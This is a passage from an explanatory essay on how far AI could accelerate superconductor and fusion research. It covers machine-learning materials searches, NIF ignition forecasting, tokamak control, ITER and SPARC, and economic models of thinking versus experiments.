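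The estimate could still be wrong. Physicists in the 1960s also inferred a limit from the materials they knew, and hydrides under pressure later far exceeded it. Gao and colleagues' limit deserves more trust because they have a much larger sample and a physical reason for the trade-off, but 20,000 metals are a small fraction of the possible materials.

If they are right, theory works best for the materials least likely to superconduct at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The cuprates already exceed the conventional limit, but nobody can calculate the maximum temperature for an unconventional superconductor, and nobody knows whether a room-temperature one exists. The problem therefore differs from curing a disease slowly, because an AI might search very well and find nothing.

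An AI could work on the theory instead. Physicists have published tens of thousands of papers on the cuprates, and the data needed to choose between the rival explanations may already be in them. If a theory reliably predicted critical temperatures, much of the search could be done by calculation. But density functional theory (DFT) handles the cuprates badly because their electrons are strongly correlated, and even the correct theory might take too much computation to use on each new compound.

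### Two finds by machine learning

In June 2026 a team led by Aalto University in Finland reported two superconductors it had found with the help of machine learning. The team looked for crystals in which some of the atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Many electrons in such a lattice can have almost the same energy, which can favour superconductivity. The team screened candidates with a machine-learning model, then examined the best ones with slower quantum calculations. Researchers at Rice University in Texas melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and cooled the results.

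Both materials superconduct, but only at extremely low temperatures. Albu Mustaf and colleagues measured transition temperatures of 0.81 K for YRu3B2, a compound of yttrium, ruthenium and boron, and 0.95 K for LuRu3B2, which has lutetium instead of yttrium. The predicted temperatures were 3.37 K and 1.88 K, respectively. *YRu3B2* (2025), a separate paper from the same month as the Rice measurements, also identifies the yttrium compound as a superconductor.

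An error of a factor of two to four is larger than the errors in the hydride predictions, and the formula explains much of the difference. Working backwards from the measured critical temperature of YRu3B2, Albu Mustaf and colleagues got a λ of 0.44, while DFT gave 0.477, which is 8% more. When binding is that weak, an 8% increase in λ raises the calculated critical temperature by about 60%, compared with about 6% at λ = 2. Calculation is therefore more dependable for strong superconductors, which are the kind researchers hope to find.

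The team also nearly missed LuRu3B2. The original screening left it out because the team's calculations suggested that the crystal might be unstable at low temperatures. Someone had to make it to find out that it was good enough.

The Aalto team hopes to extend such searches to billions of materials, which would find many more compounds like magnesium diboride if they exist. In a comment on 张's article, an editor warns that a model trained on a biased database could overlook truly new structures. The calculations that follow have a similar bias, because they assume that vibrations pair the electrons and so would have given no reason to select the cuprates.

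### The record at ordinary pressure

While theorists searched by computer, the record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure stood at 133 K from 1993 until 2026. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reports a new record of 151 K in the same mercury cuprate that set the old one. Researchers already knew that pressure raises this material's transition temperature, which reaches 164 K at 31 GPa. The University of Houston team wanted to keep some of that increase after removing the pressure.

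Deng and colleagues squeezed a crystal about a tenth of a millimetre across to 18.9 GPa, where it superconducted up to 158 K. Then they cooled it to 4.2 K, where the atoms have too little energy to rearrange themselves, and released the pressure suddenly. When they warmed the crystal again, it superconducted up to 151 K. In another run, releasing the pressure at 77 K preserved superconductivity only up to 139 K. X-rays showed no new crystal structure, so the team thinks that strain or defects hold the material in its altered state, though they haven't worked out the details.

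The improvement doesn't last if the crystal gets warm. One sample's transition temperature dropped from 147 to 143 K after time at room temperature. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that the altered state survives for at least three days at 77 K. A year earlier, Gao and colleagues had called using the same technique on hydrides highly speculative. The Houston result makes it more plausible, but the hydrides need five to ten times as much pressure and might fall apart.

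The record came more from skill with diamond anvils and low-temperature equipment than from any theory. Deng and colleagues used DFT to look for features that might help trap the altered state, but their calculations didn't predict the 151 K record.

In one run, the resistance of a sample released from 29.7 GPa changed in a way that suggested superconductivity up to 172 K. The signal was gone when the team cooled the sample again, and they have never been able to reproduce it. The signal could have come from a short-lived superconductor or a measurement fault. More thought about that one curve won't show which, so the record is 151 K for now.

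### LK-99

A more famous claim took less than a month to settle. On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team posted two papers online that claimed a superconductor worked at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K, or 127 °C. The material, LK-99, was a lead phosphate with some of the lead replaced by copper. The team showed a sharp fall in resistance near 104 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. The ingredients were cheap and the recipe took about four days, so laboratories and amateurs around the world tried to make it.

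Theory at first seemed to support the claim. Within ten days, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published DFT calculations showing that the electrons in LK-99 might bunch together in energy, as they do in several known superconductors. Many people online took this as confirmation that LK-99 was a superconductor, though the calculations didn't prove it and Griffin didn't say they did.

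The chemist Prashant Jain recognised 104 °C as about the temperature at which copper sulphide, an impurity the recipe produces, changes its structure and its resistance drops sharply. Researchers in Beijing measured samples containing copper sulphide and saw the same kind of drop. Others found that flakes of LK-99 could half-float because they were slightly magnetic, like iron. In mid-August a team at the Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart described pure crystals of LK-99 without any sulphur. The crystals were purple, transparent and highly insulating, with a resistance in the millions of ohms.

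Both explanations predicted a fall in resistance, so repeating the original measurement on impure samples could hardly distinguish them. A pure crystal could, because it would superconduct under only one of them. Jain's connection needed no laboratory, and an AI that had read the old papers on copper sulphide could have made it on the first day. That would have made most physicists doubtful, but somebody still had to grow the crystals to settle the question. With a dependable theory of unconventional superconductors, a calculation might have settled it instead.

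### Periodic Labs

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and led research at OpenAI, left in 2025 to start Periodic Labs, a company based on this argument. His co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, had worked on GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for predicting crystals. They raised $300 million to combine language models and physical simulations with a laboratory that tests the models' ideas. Fedus wrote at the launch that "intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient," according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. Cubuk told Physics Today, in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, that theory and simulation are not enough in solid-state physics. He also said that one of the company's goals is to find new superconductors.

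Fedus gave a fuller version in an October 2026 podcast, which 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) summarises. He imagined a superintelligence that had read everything people know. It could discard contradictory claims, run simulations and arrive at several hypotheses about the world, but it could not narrow them down further without a way to test them. Like Zitnik and colleagues, he contrasted this with mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

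He also thinks that the published record is poor training data. Two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers say "we synthesised this material" but leave out many of the choices involved in making it. Scientists also rarely publish failures. If 19 out of 20 recipes fail and only the successful one is published, a model trained on the papers will learn that recipes nearly always work. This may partly explain why language models wrote only one plausible recipe out of about 500 in Discovered Materials' test. a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs* adds that published figures for formation enthalpy, the heat that a compound absorbs or gives off as it forms, are too noisy to train accurate models. a16z is a venture capital firm that has invested in Periodic Labs, but chemists make similar complaints.

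The argument is strongest for unconventional superconductors, where there is no reliable theory to simulate, and weaker for hydrides, where theorists predicted which compounds to make before anyone had made them. Fedus's comparison with mathematics also omits that experiments can settle some questions about materials quickly. Researchers settled the LK-99 claim in three and a half weeks, with no central organisation and many of them working in their spare time. If an AI had good ideas about what to test, the experiments might not delay it for long.

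Periodic's main result so far is Neon, an AI model it released in September 2026. Neon has about a trillion parameters, and Periodic gave it extra training on data from its own laboratory. The model interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which show how the atoms in a sample are arranged, and it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. Interpreting these patterns is a sensible place to begin, because Berkeley's A-Lab was weakest at identifying its products, and a laboratory that doesn't know what it has made can't learn much from whether it superconducts. The result also supports Fedus's point about data, since a leading general model did worse than one trained on data from relevant experiments. When Contrary Research updated its company profile, *Periodic Labs*, in September 2026, Periodic was still aiming to find a high-temperature superconductor.

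Fedus says that soon after the team set up its first small laboratory, its scientists and engineers were getting more data than they could understand, and they asked for help. The company had expected to be short of experiments, but it was short of the intelligence needed to interpret them, which in Amodei's comparison means it had planes but too few pilots.

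## Fusion power

Fusion, which powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Physicists have known for decades which fusion reaction would best suit a power station, whereas a room-temperature superconductor may not exist. The reaction combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron, but no power station uses it yet.

To build a fusion reactor, engineers have to predict how the turbulent fuel will behave, keep it under control, find materials that withstand the neutrons, and assemble a machine with millions of parts. More intelligence would help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

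### What a reactor has to achieve

Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. The fuel therefore has to be hotter than 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. Physicists measure such temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

Each reaction releases 17,600 keV. The helium nucleus carries 3,500 keV of this energy and can stay in the plasma and heat it. The neutron carries the rest and escapes. The plasma ignites when the helium heats it at least as fast as it loses heat, and it then needs no outside heating.

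Suppose each cubic metre contains n fuel nuclei, half of each kind, at temperature T. In each second, n²R/4 reactions take place there, where R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The plasma holds 3nT of heat and loses it over the confinement time τ, roughly how long it would take to cool if the heating stopped. With E for the 3,500 keV, ignition requires:

(n²R/4) × E ≥ 3nT/τ

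Multiplying both sides by 4Tτ/(nRE) gives:

nTτ ≥ 12T²/(RE)

The left side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. At 15 keV, R is about 2.7 × 10^-22 cubic metres per second, so the triple product must reach about 2.9 × 10^21 keV s/m³. The requirement is higher at much higher or lower temperatures, so physicists usually quote the minimum, about 3 × 10^21.

A tokamak, a machine that holds plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, uses fuel about 250,000 times thinner than air. At 15 keV, the plasma would have to keep its heat for about two seconds. Laser fusion compresses the fuel to about 10^31 nuclei per cubic metre, but only for about a ten-billionth of a second.

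Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled the results of many machines, and they updated the list in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025). These are some of the tokamaks, with projections for the two most important machines under construction:

| Tokamak | Year | Temperature (keV) | Nuclei per m³ | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
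|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| JET | 2021 | 11 | 8.5 × 10^19 | 0.23 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| SPARC (projected) | 2027 | 20 | 4 × 10^20 | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10^21 |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 20 | 1 × 10^20 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10^21 |

Between 1969 and 1995 the tokamak record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months. It has not risen since. Physicists still had ideas after 1995, but nobody has yet finished a machine designed to greatly exceed the record.

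The triple product can also be misleading. Wurzel and Hsu warn that a high temperature can't make up for a low density or a short confinement time. At TFTR's 43 keV, the formula requires a triple product of more than 7 × 10^21, and TFTR reached only about a tenth of that. A more direct measure is the gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. JET has held the tokamak record since 1997, with a Q of about two-thirds. A tokamak power station may not need full ignition, but it would need a Q far above 1.

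### Forecasting ignition with lasers

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is a good test of how far simulation can replace experiment. It fires 192 lasers into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a small capsule of deuterium and tritium. Full-scale shots are expensive, so the designers rely heavily on simulations. When experiments began in 2010, the designers expected ignition by 2012 based on their simulations, but NIF didn't achieve it until December 2022.

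*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) includes an analysis by Clark and colleagues of a fusion shot from March 2012. A simulation of a perfectly symmetrical implosion produced 3.3 × 10^16 neutrons. The real shot produced 4.2 × 10^14, about 80 times fewer.

Clark and colleagues then added the imperfections. Uneven X-rays cut the simulated output to about an eighth, and roughness on the capsule's surface cut it to a fifth. The "tent", an extremely thin plastic film that held the capsule in place, had the largest effect, cutting the output to a fifteenth. A three-dimensional simulation with every imperfection included gave 6.0 × 10^14 neutrons, only 1.4 times the measured number.

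So the designers could explain most of that failure without any new physics. This supports Amodei's view, because a larger and cleverer team with better computers might have noticed the problem with the tent before the shot. But Clark and colleagues published their analysis four years afterwards, when they knew which imperfections mattered and had measurements to guide them. It is also easier to make a simulation match a result that is already known. Brian Spears, who led the laboratory's work on combining AI with simulation, told Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) that the models have approximations and shortcomings. The models also can't include undiscovered physics.

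Over the next decade, the team changed the timing of the laser pulse and replaced the plastic capsules with larger diamond ones. NIF could fire only about ten full-scale shots a year. In August 2021, one shot released 1.35 megajoules (MJ), about 70% of the laser's energy. When the team repeated the experiment, tiny differences in the capsules and the laser made the results much worse.

Those disappointing repeats made a better forecast possible. The team first trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations to estimate a simulation's result almost instantly. They then used about a million of these estimates to work out which combinations of imperfections would explain the measurements from the August shot and its repeats. This gave a distribution of the imperfections that tend to occur at NIF. Finally, the team ran a few dozen simulations of a new design, adjusted the network to match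 them, and calculated how often the new design would ignite despite the same imperfections.

The new design used a slightly thicker capsule and 2.05 MJ of laser light instead of 1.9 MJ. On 5 December 2022 it released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5.

Accounts differ on the probability of ignition that the model predicted before the shot. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports a probability above 70%, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives it as 74%. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* says the prediction that managers saw a few days before the shot was 50.2%, and Kustowski and colleagues later gave 48%. Kelli Humbird, one of the model's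 developers, told Gizmodo that later changes to its physics raised the figure from about 50% to 70%, which probably explains the difference. The forecast made before the shot was therefore probably close to 50%.

One success can't show whether 74% or 50% was the better figure, because ignition is only about 1.5 times as likely at 74% as at 50%. The comparison with the 2021 design is more informative, since the model gave that design only a 7% or 17% chance of ignition, depending on the version. The team could see before firing that the changes had made ignition much more likely. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the new design also agreed with the model.

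By May 2025, eight shots at NIF had released more energy than the laser delivered, and the best had released 4.13 times as much. NIF is still far from a power station. The laser takes roughly 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, about 35 times what the best shot released, and a power station would have to fire many times a second.

### Turbulence

In a tokamak, charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines that loop around the ring. Collisions alone would let their heat out slowly, but turbulent eddies carry it out much faster. The motion is chaotic, so no single eddy can be predicted far ahead, but designers only need the average rate at which heat escapes, because that determines the confinement time.

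Even the average is hard to compute. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, will hold about 840 cubic metres of plasma, whose smallest eddies will be less than a tenth of a millimetre across. A grid with points a tenth of a millimetre apart would need nearly 10^15 points, and the computer would also have to track the particles' different speeds at each one. Physicists avoid much of this work by simulating small regions of the plasma and averaging over the fastest motions. That makes the calculation possible, but it is still slow, and the results depend on conditions at the plasma's edge that are hard to predict.

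Designers have therefore relied on a formula, fitted to measurements from many tokamaks, that relates confinement time to a machine's size, current, heating power and other properties. In this formula, doubling the radius makes the confinement time about four times as long, which is the main reason ITER is so big. The formula describes how past machines behaved without fully explaining why.

In 1982 physicists using the German tokamak ASDEX found that, with enough heating, the turbulence near the plasma's edge suddenly died down and the confinement time roughly doubled. No theory had predicted this high-confinement mode, or H-mode, and physicists still can't fully calculate when it will start. Both ITER and SPARC, a smaller tokamak that the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts, are designed to use it.

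AI is making these calculations faster. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes a partnership with CFS based on TORAX, a program that simulates how heat, current and matter move through the core of a plasma. TORAX can use neural networks in place of its slowest calculations. CFS could use it to run millions of virtual experiments before switching SPARC on. AI agents can also search for the combinations of magnet currents, fuel injection and heating that would produce the most energy without damaging the machine.

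The simulations are limited because they have to match data from older tokamaks, and SPARC's plasma should behave differently. Helium nuclei carry about a fifth of the fusion energy, so their heating equals Q/5 times the heating from outside. Helium provided roughly 12% of the heat at JET's record Q of about two-thirds, and would provide two-thirds of it at a Q of 10. The plasma would then largely determine its own temperature, and the temperature and turbulence would affect each other. An AI could prepare a good set of predictions, but no existing tokamak plasma could show which of them are right. Google DeepMind expects to adjust the plans quickly once SPARC's first data arrive.

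### Keeping the plasma under control

A plasma that bulges or twists can hit the wall within a fraction of a second. In the worst cases, called disruptions, it loses nearly all its heat in thousandths of a second. ITER's plasma will hold about 350 MJ of heat, as much energy as 80 kilograms of TNT, so a few bad disruptions could damage the machine.

Within fusion, AI has its clearest record in controlling the plasma. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to control the magnets of a Swiss tokamak called TCV. After training in a simulator, the program adjusted 19 magnetic coils on the real machine 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several complicated arrangements, including two separate plasmas at once.

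In 2024 a team led from Princeton used a similar method at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The team wanted to avoid tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect and let heat escape. A neural network trained on past experiments estimated the risk up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and a controller changed the heating and the plasma's shape to reduce that risk.

In its work with CFS, Google DeepMind is trying to control more things at once. At full power, SPARC's exhaust heat will fall on a small area of the wall. One solution is to move the hot spot back and forth with magnets, so that no part of the wall gets too hot. DeepMind is training controllers in simulation to do this while keeping fusion power high. As of October 2025 this work was at an early stage, and nobody could test the controllers on SPARC until the machine was running.

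Extra intelligence should be very useful here. Practising in a simulator costs little, and disruptions there damage nothing. Even a mind 100 times faster than ours would be too slow to control a plasma by thinking about each adjustment, but a member of Amodei's country could design and train the small networks that control it. Control would still depend on what the sensors can detect and how quickly the magnets can respond. The DIII-D controller also learned from years of records, including many of plasmas that went wrong. A new machine has no such records, and nobody will want to collect many examples of failure on a machine as expensive as ITER.

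### Materials that survive neutrons

Neutrons carry four-fifths of the energy from each reaction. They have no electric charge, so magnets can't hold them back, and they fly into the walls. A power station needs these collisions for the heat that makes its electricity, but they also knock atoms in the walls out of position. In a typical design, each atom in the steel nearest the plasma would be knocked out of place about ten times a year, on average. Most atoms settle back into the crystal, but the damage that remains makes the steel brittle.

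Engineers have tested many steels in fission reactors, but neutrons from fusion have several times as much energy as most neutrons in those reactors. They more often break up the nuclei they hit, which leaves helium inside the metal. For the same number of atoms knocked out of place, fusion neutrons can produce more than ten times as much helium in steel. The helium collects in bubbles that swell and weaken the metal, so a steel that lasts for years in a fission reactor might fail much sooner in a fusion plant.

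SPARC and ITER won't show whether materials can withstand years of fusion neutrons, because both will run in pulses and spend much of their time switched off. Over its whole life, ITER's inner wall will probably suffer less damage than a power station's would in a few months. Engineers therefore want a facility built just to produce suitable neutrons. Spain and its European partners are building one, IFMIF-DONES, near Granada. It will fire a beam of deuterium nuclei into flowing liquid lithium, which releases neutrons with energies similar to those from fusion. It won't start testing materials until the 2030s.

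The tests will be slow. Suppose a steel has to survive 50 displacements per atom, and the facility can cause 20 a year. Each round of testing would take two and a half years, so three rounds, with the alloy improved between rounds using the latest results, would take at least seven and a half. Testing many alloys at once helps, but the samples have to be tiny because the beam is at full strength only in a space of less than half a litre.

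Simulation can't yet replace these tests. A simulation that follows individual atoms usually advances in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second, so five years in a reactor would take about 1.6 × 10^23 steps, one after another. At a billion steps a second, far faster than present computers can simulate a useful piece of steel, this would take five million years. Physicists use simplified models for the slow growth of bubbles, but those models need measured rates. Researchers can also bombard the steel with heavy charged particles, which can do years' worth of damage in days. But the particles damage only a thin layer, and bubbles may form differently when damage builds up that quickly. Researchers still need the slow test to check how reliable the fast one is, as with the heated plastic used to imitate 20 years of ageing.

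A power station also has to make its own tritium fuel. Tritium is radioactive, and half of any supply decays in about 12 years. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, while the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. Designs therefore surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons are lost, so the design also needs materials that release extra neutrons.

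Nobody has yet run a full system for making tritium from lithium at a fusion plant. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) announced that the company would join a British programme to test the process. An AI could calculate many arrangements of lithium, but someone will have to measure how much tritium comes out, how much soaks into the walls, and how quickly the plant can recover it.

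### SPARC and ITER

ITER's seven members, including the European Union, China and the United States, signed the agreement to build it in 2006, hoping to produce the first plasma in 2016. ITER has a million components and ten million parts, which the members make separately and ship to France. In 2022 engineers found that cooling pipes had cracked and that the edges of some vacuum vessel sectors did not match well enough to weld. They had to lift out a section they had already installed, and the repairs took years.

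Assembly has gone better recently. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the nine large modules that form the ring, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported in October that Europe had finished the last of its sectors. The seventh module went in that November, according to Xinhua's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (2026). With its lifting gear it weighed nearly 1,400 tonnes, and the crane lowered it 30 metres into a space with about five centimetres to spare on each side. The crew paused several times to let it stop swinging. The last two modules should follow by mid-2027. Hochwarth's *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (2026) explains that twelve robots will then have to weld the nine sectors together without distorting the ring.

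SPARC is much smaller than ITER because it has stronger magnets. For a given design, the plasma pressure that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, B. Fusion power per cubic metre of plasma rises with the square of the pressure, so it can rise as B^4. SPARC's field will be 12.2 tesla and ITER's 5.3, so SPARC could in theory produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre.

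The stronger magnets use a relative of the yttrium cuprate that physicists discovered in 1987. It took more than 30 years to turn that brittle ceramic into long, dependable tape and the tape into a magnet large enough for fusion. CFS, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, tested its first large magnet in 2021. By August 2026 it had tested 13 of the production magnets that form SPARC's ring. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, quotes a CFS engineer as saying that they all perform almost identically.

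Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (October 2025) reported that SPARC would be fully switched on in late 2026 or early 2027. In August 2026 Shankland, who works for the company building SPARC, wrote that it would start operating in the coming months. The team will begin with weak plasmas and gradually increase the power until Q passes 1. They could reach that point by running the magnets at full strength in an ordinary plasma, or at lower strength in H-mode.

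CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so it could perform several times worse than planned and still exceed a Q of 1. Success is therefore fairly likely even if the turbulence predictions are somewhat wrong.

CFS is already planning a power station in Virginia called ARC. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five papers on ARC's physics in June, and in August World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reported the company's latest funding. ARC should produce 400 megawatts of electricity and join the grid in the early 2030s, according to NEI Magazine. Fusion companies have often missed their dates, and this schedule leaves only a few years to learn from SPARC.

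### How much of the remaining time is thinking

ITER has the clearest long-term schedule. Its 2024 plan has research starting in 2034, and Wurzel and Hsu give 2039 for its main experiments with deuterium and tritium. Counting from the end of 2026, the remaining time divides roughly as follows:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Installing the last two modules | 0.5 |
| Welding, fitting the other equipment and checking that it works | 7 |
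| Experiments before the main deuterium–tritium runs | 5 |

About 60% of the scheduled time is construction and 40% is testing. The schedule has no separate stage for thinking, because engineers do it throughout, and it doesn't show how often they wait for an answer. If thinking took up a quarter of every stage and an AI made it instant, the 12.5 years would fall to about 9.4, or to about 11.3 if it took up a tenth. The published dates don't show which share is closer to the truth.

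But construction can be sped up more than the growth of a cell can. Workers lowered the seventh module about four months after the sixth, and lowering it took only 24 hours. Most of those four months went on preparing the parts and the site, which more workers, better robots or better planning could speed up. An AI that checked every component's measurements as it left the factory might also have caught ITER's badly fitting sectors before they reached France. Avoiding one such mistake could save more time than years of faster design work.

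SPARC is evidence that choosing a different machine saves the most time. If it works, CFS will have reached net energy about nine years after its founding, while ITER will have taken 33 years from its agreement to its main experiments. The comparison is not quite fair, because ITER is meant to sustain its plasma for much longer and CFS learned from the research behind ITER. Even so, a country of geniuses would do more for fusion by finding designs that are easier to build than by helping finish ITER sooner.

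This would not have let them skip the experiments. The designers of SPARC needed a superconductor that people found by experiment, a kind of plasma that appeared unexpectedly, and decades of records from other tokamaks. Now that these are available, getting a Q above 1 may require little new science. Kelly was right that no AI could have gone from old experiments to working fusion "in a day", but much of the waiting he had in mind is already over.

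Reliable power stations are further off because the neutron tests have barely begun, but engineers may not have to wait for all of them. The original design for ARC, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2015, has magnets that can be taken apart so that workers can replace the whole inner vessel every year or two. Such a plant could start running before anyone knew how long its steel would last, and each old vessel would provide data for designing the next. But if the steel lasted only a few months, the plant would be closed for repairs so much of the time that its electricity might be too expensive to sell.

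## What the limits imply for forecasts of scientific progress

Forecasters usually say how much thinking they expect AI to add, but less often how far that thinking could replace experiments, even though their forecasts depend on it just as much. The elasticity of substitution is economists' measure of how easily one input to production can replace another.

### Ceilings on progress

Suppose that a field's yearly progress, Y, depends on the amount of thinking, T, and the amount of experimenting, E, that go into it. Economists often describe such a case with the constant-elasticity production function:

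Y = [aT^r + (1 − a)E^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity, and a is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. Let T, E and Y all equal 1 today, and give thinking and experiments equal weight, so that a is 1/2. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 2TE / (T + E)

If E stays at 1, ten times as much thinking gives 20/11, or 1.82 times as much progress. A thousand times as much gives 1.998, and even unlimited thinking only doubles output. At an elasticity of 1, the formula turns into Y = √(TE). A hundred times as much thinking then gives ten times as much progress, and there is no ceiling. Above 1, the gains are larger still:

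| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | no ceiling |

At 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, and the ceiling is 1/(1 − a). In a field where experiments have a weight of 1 in 100, unlimited thinking could make progress 100 times as fast. Once a field is near its ceiling, more thinking does little to speed it up unless it leads to more laboratories or to methods that need fewer experiments.

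The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, used a formula of this kind to answer Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence. In his model, if AI makes thinking almost free, a laboratory can spend the savings on experiments. Suppose the laboratory originally spends half its budget on each and the elasticity is 0.5. Unlimited thinking doubles its output, and running twice as many experiments doubles it again, to four times the original. With this elasticity, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s)², where s is the share of today's budget that goes on tasks AI makes free. Progress can become ten times as fast only if s is at least 68%.

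In American and international figures, wages make up about two-thirds of research spending. An AI that replaced every researcher and technician but did not improve buildings, materials or instruments would produce a ninefold gain, just short of tenfold.

Jones also calculates how much Amodei's country of geniuses could speed up progress by taking over human research tasks. If it took over a quarter of them, progress could become at most four times as fast, however brilliant the geniuses were. A tenfold gain would require about half, and 90% would allow at most a 225-fold gain. These figures are generous because they assume that existing research machines also improve without limit, though no AI could make a particle accelerator infinitely productive. They also measure progress per dollar, so they don't account for delays that money can't shorten, such as a one-year trial.

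### Estimates of the elasticity

Nobody has measured how well an AI's thinking can replace experiments across the sciences, so economists borrow estimates from related questions. Benjamin Jones uses his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields of science and invention. The elasticity of substitution seemed to be below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But the study measured how far a strong member of a human team can make up for a weak one, which may differ from how far thinking can make up for a missing experiment.

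*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks in the American economy. It bases this figure on studies of how easily machines and buildings replace workers, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. It also cites the share of business income that goes to computers, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share would have risen as their price collapsed.

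AI research provides more relevant evidence, because its experiments are mostly training runs, which require computing instead of laboratory equipment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the staff and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the more easily it can replace researchers, the more the companies should have shifted towards it.

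Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no ceiling. In the second, they counted experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of raw computing, since bigger models need bigger tests. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

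Whitfill and Wu do not say which calculation is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and did not know how much computing each company used for research. A news report had put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at a third of its training computing, so they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. Using a fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second calculation, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. These data barely constrain the elasticity in AI research.

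The question was still open in autumn 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of computing power for experiments among those that could slow AI's self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also describes this shortage as a possible bottleneck, but doesn't include it in its model.

Even a good estimate of the elasticity might not apply to a country of geniuses. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses a forecast in which a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce raises output 300-fold at an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5-fold to 3-fold at 0.5. The comment objects that economists have data only on much smaller changes, and that an elasticity can start high and then fall quickly. For example, the first extra hour spent planning an experiment may prevent several failed attempts, while the thousandth may prevent none.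 Over longer periods, an estimate can instead be too low, because people reorganise their work. Charles Jones and Tonetti note that machines replace workers more easily once businesses have had time to automate more tasks.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold back the others. He points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as they could use in the 1970s, but they have not become 100 million times as productive. Computers can do the calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

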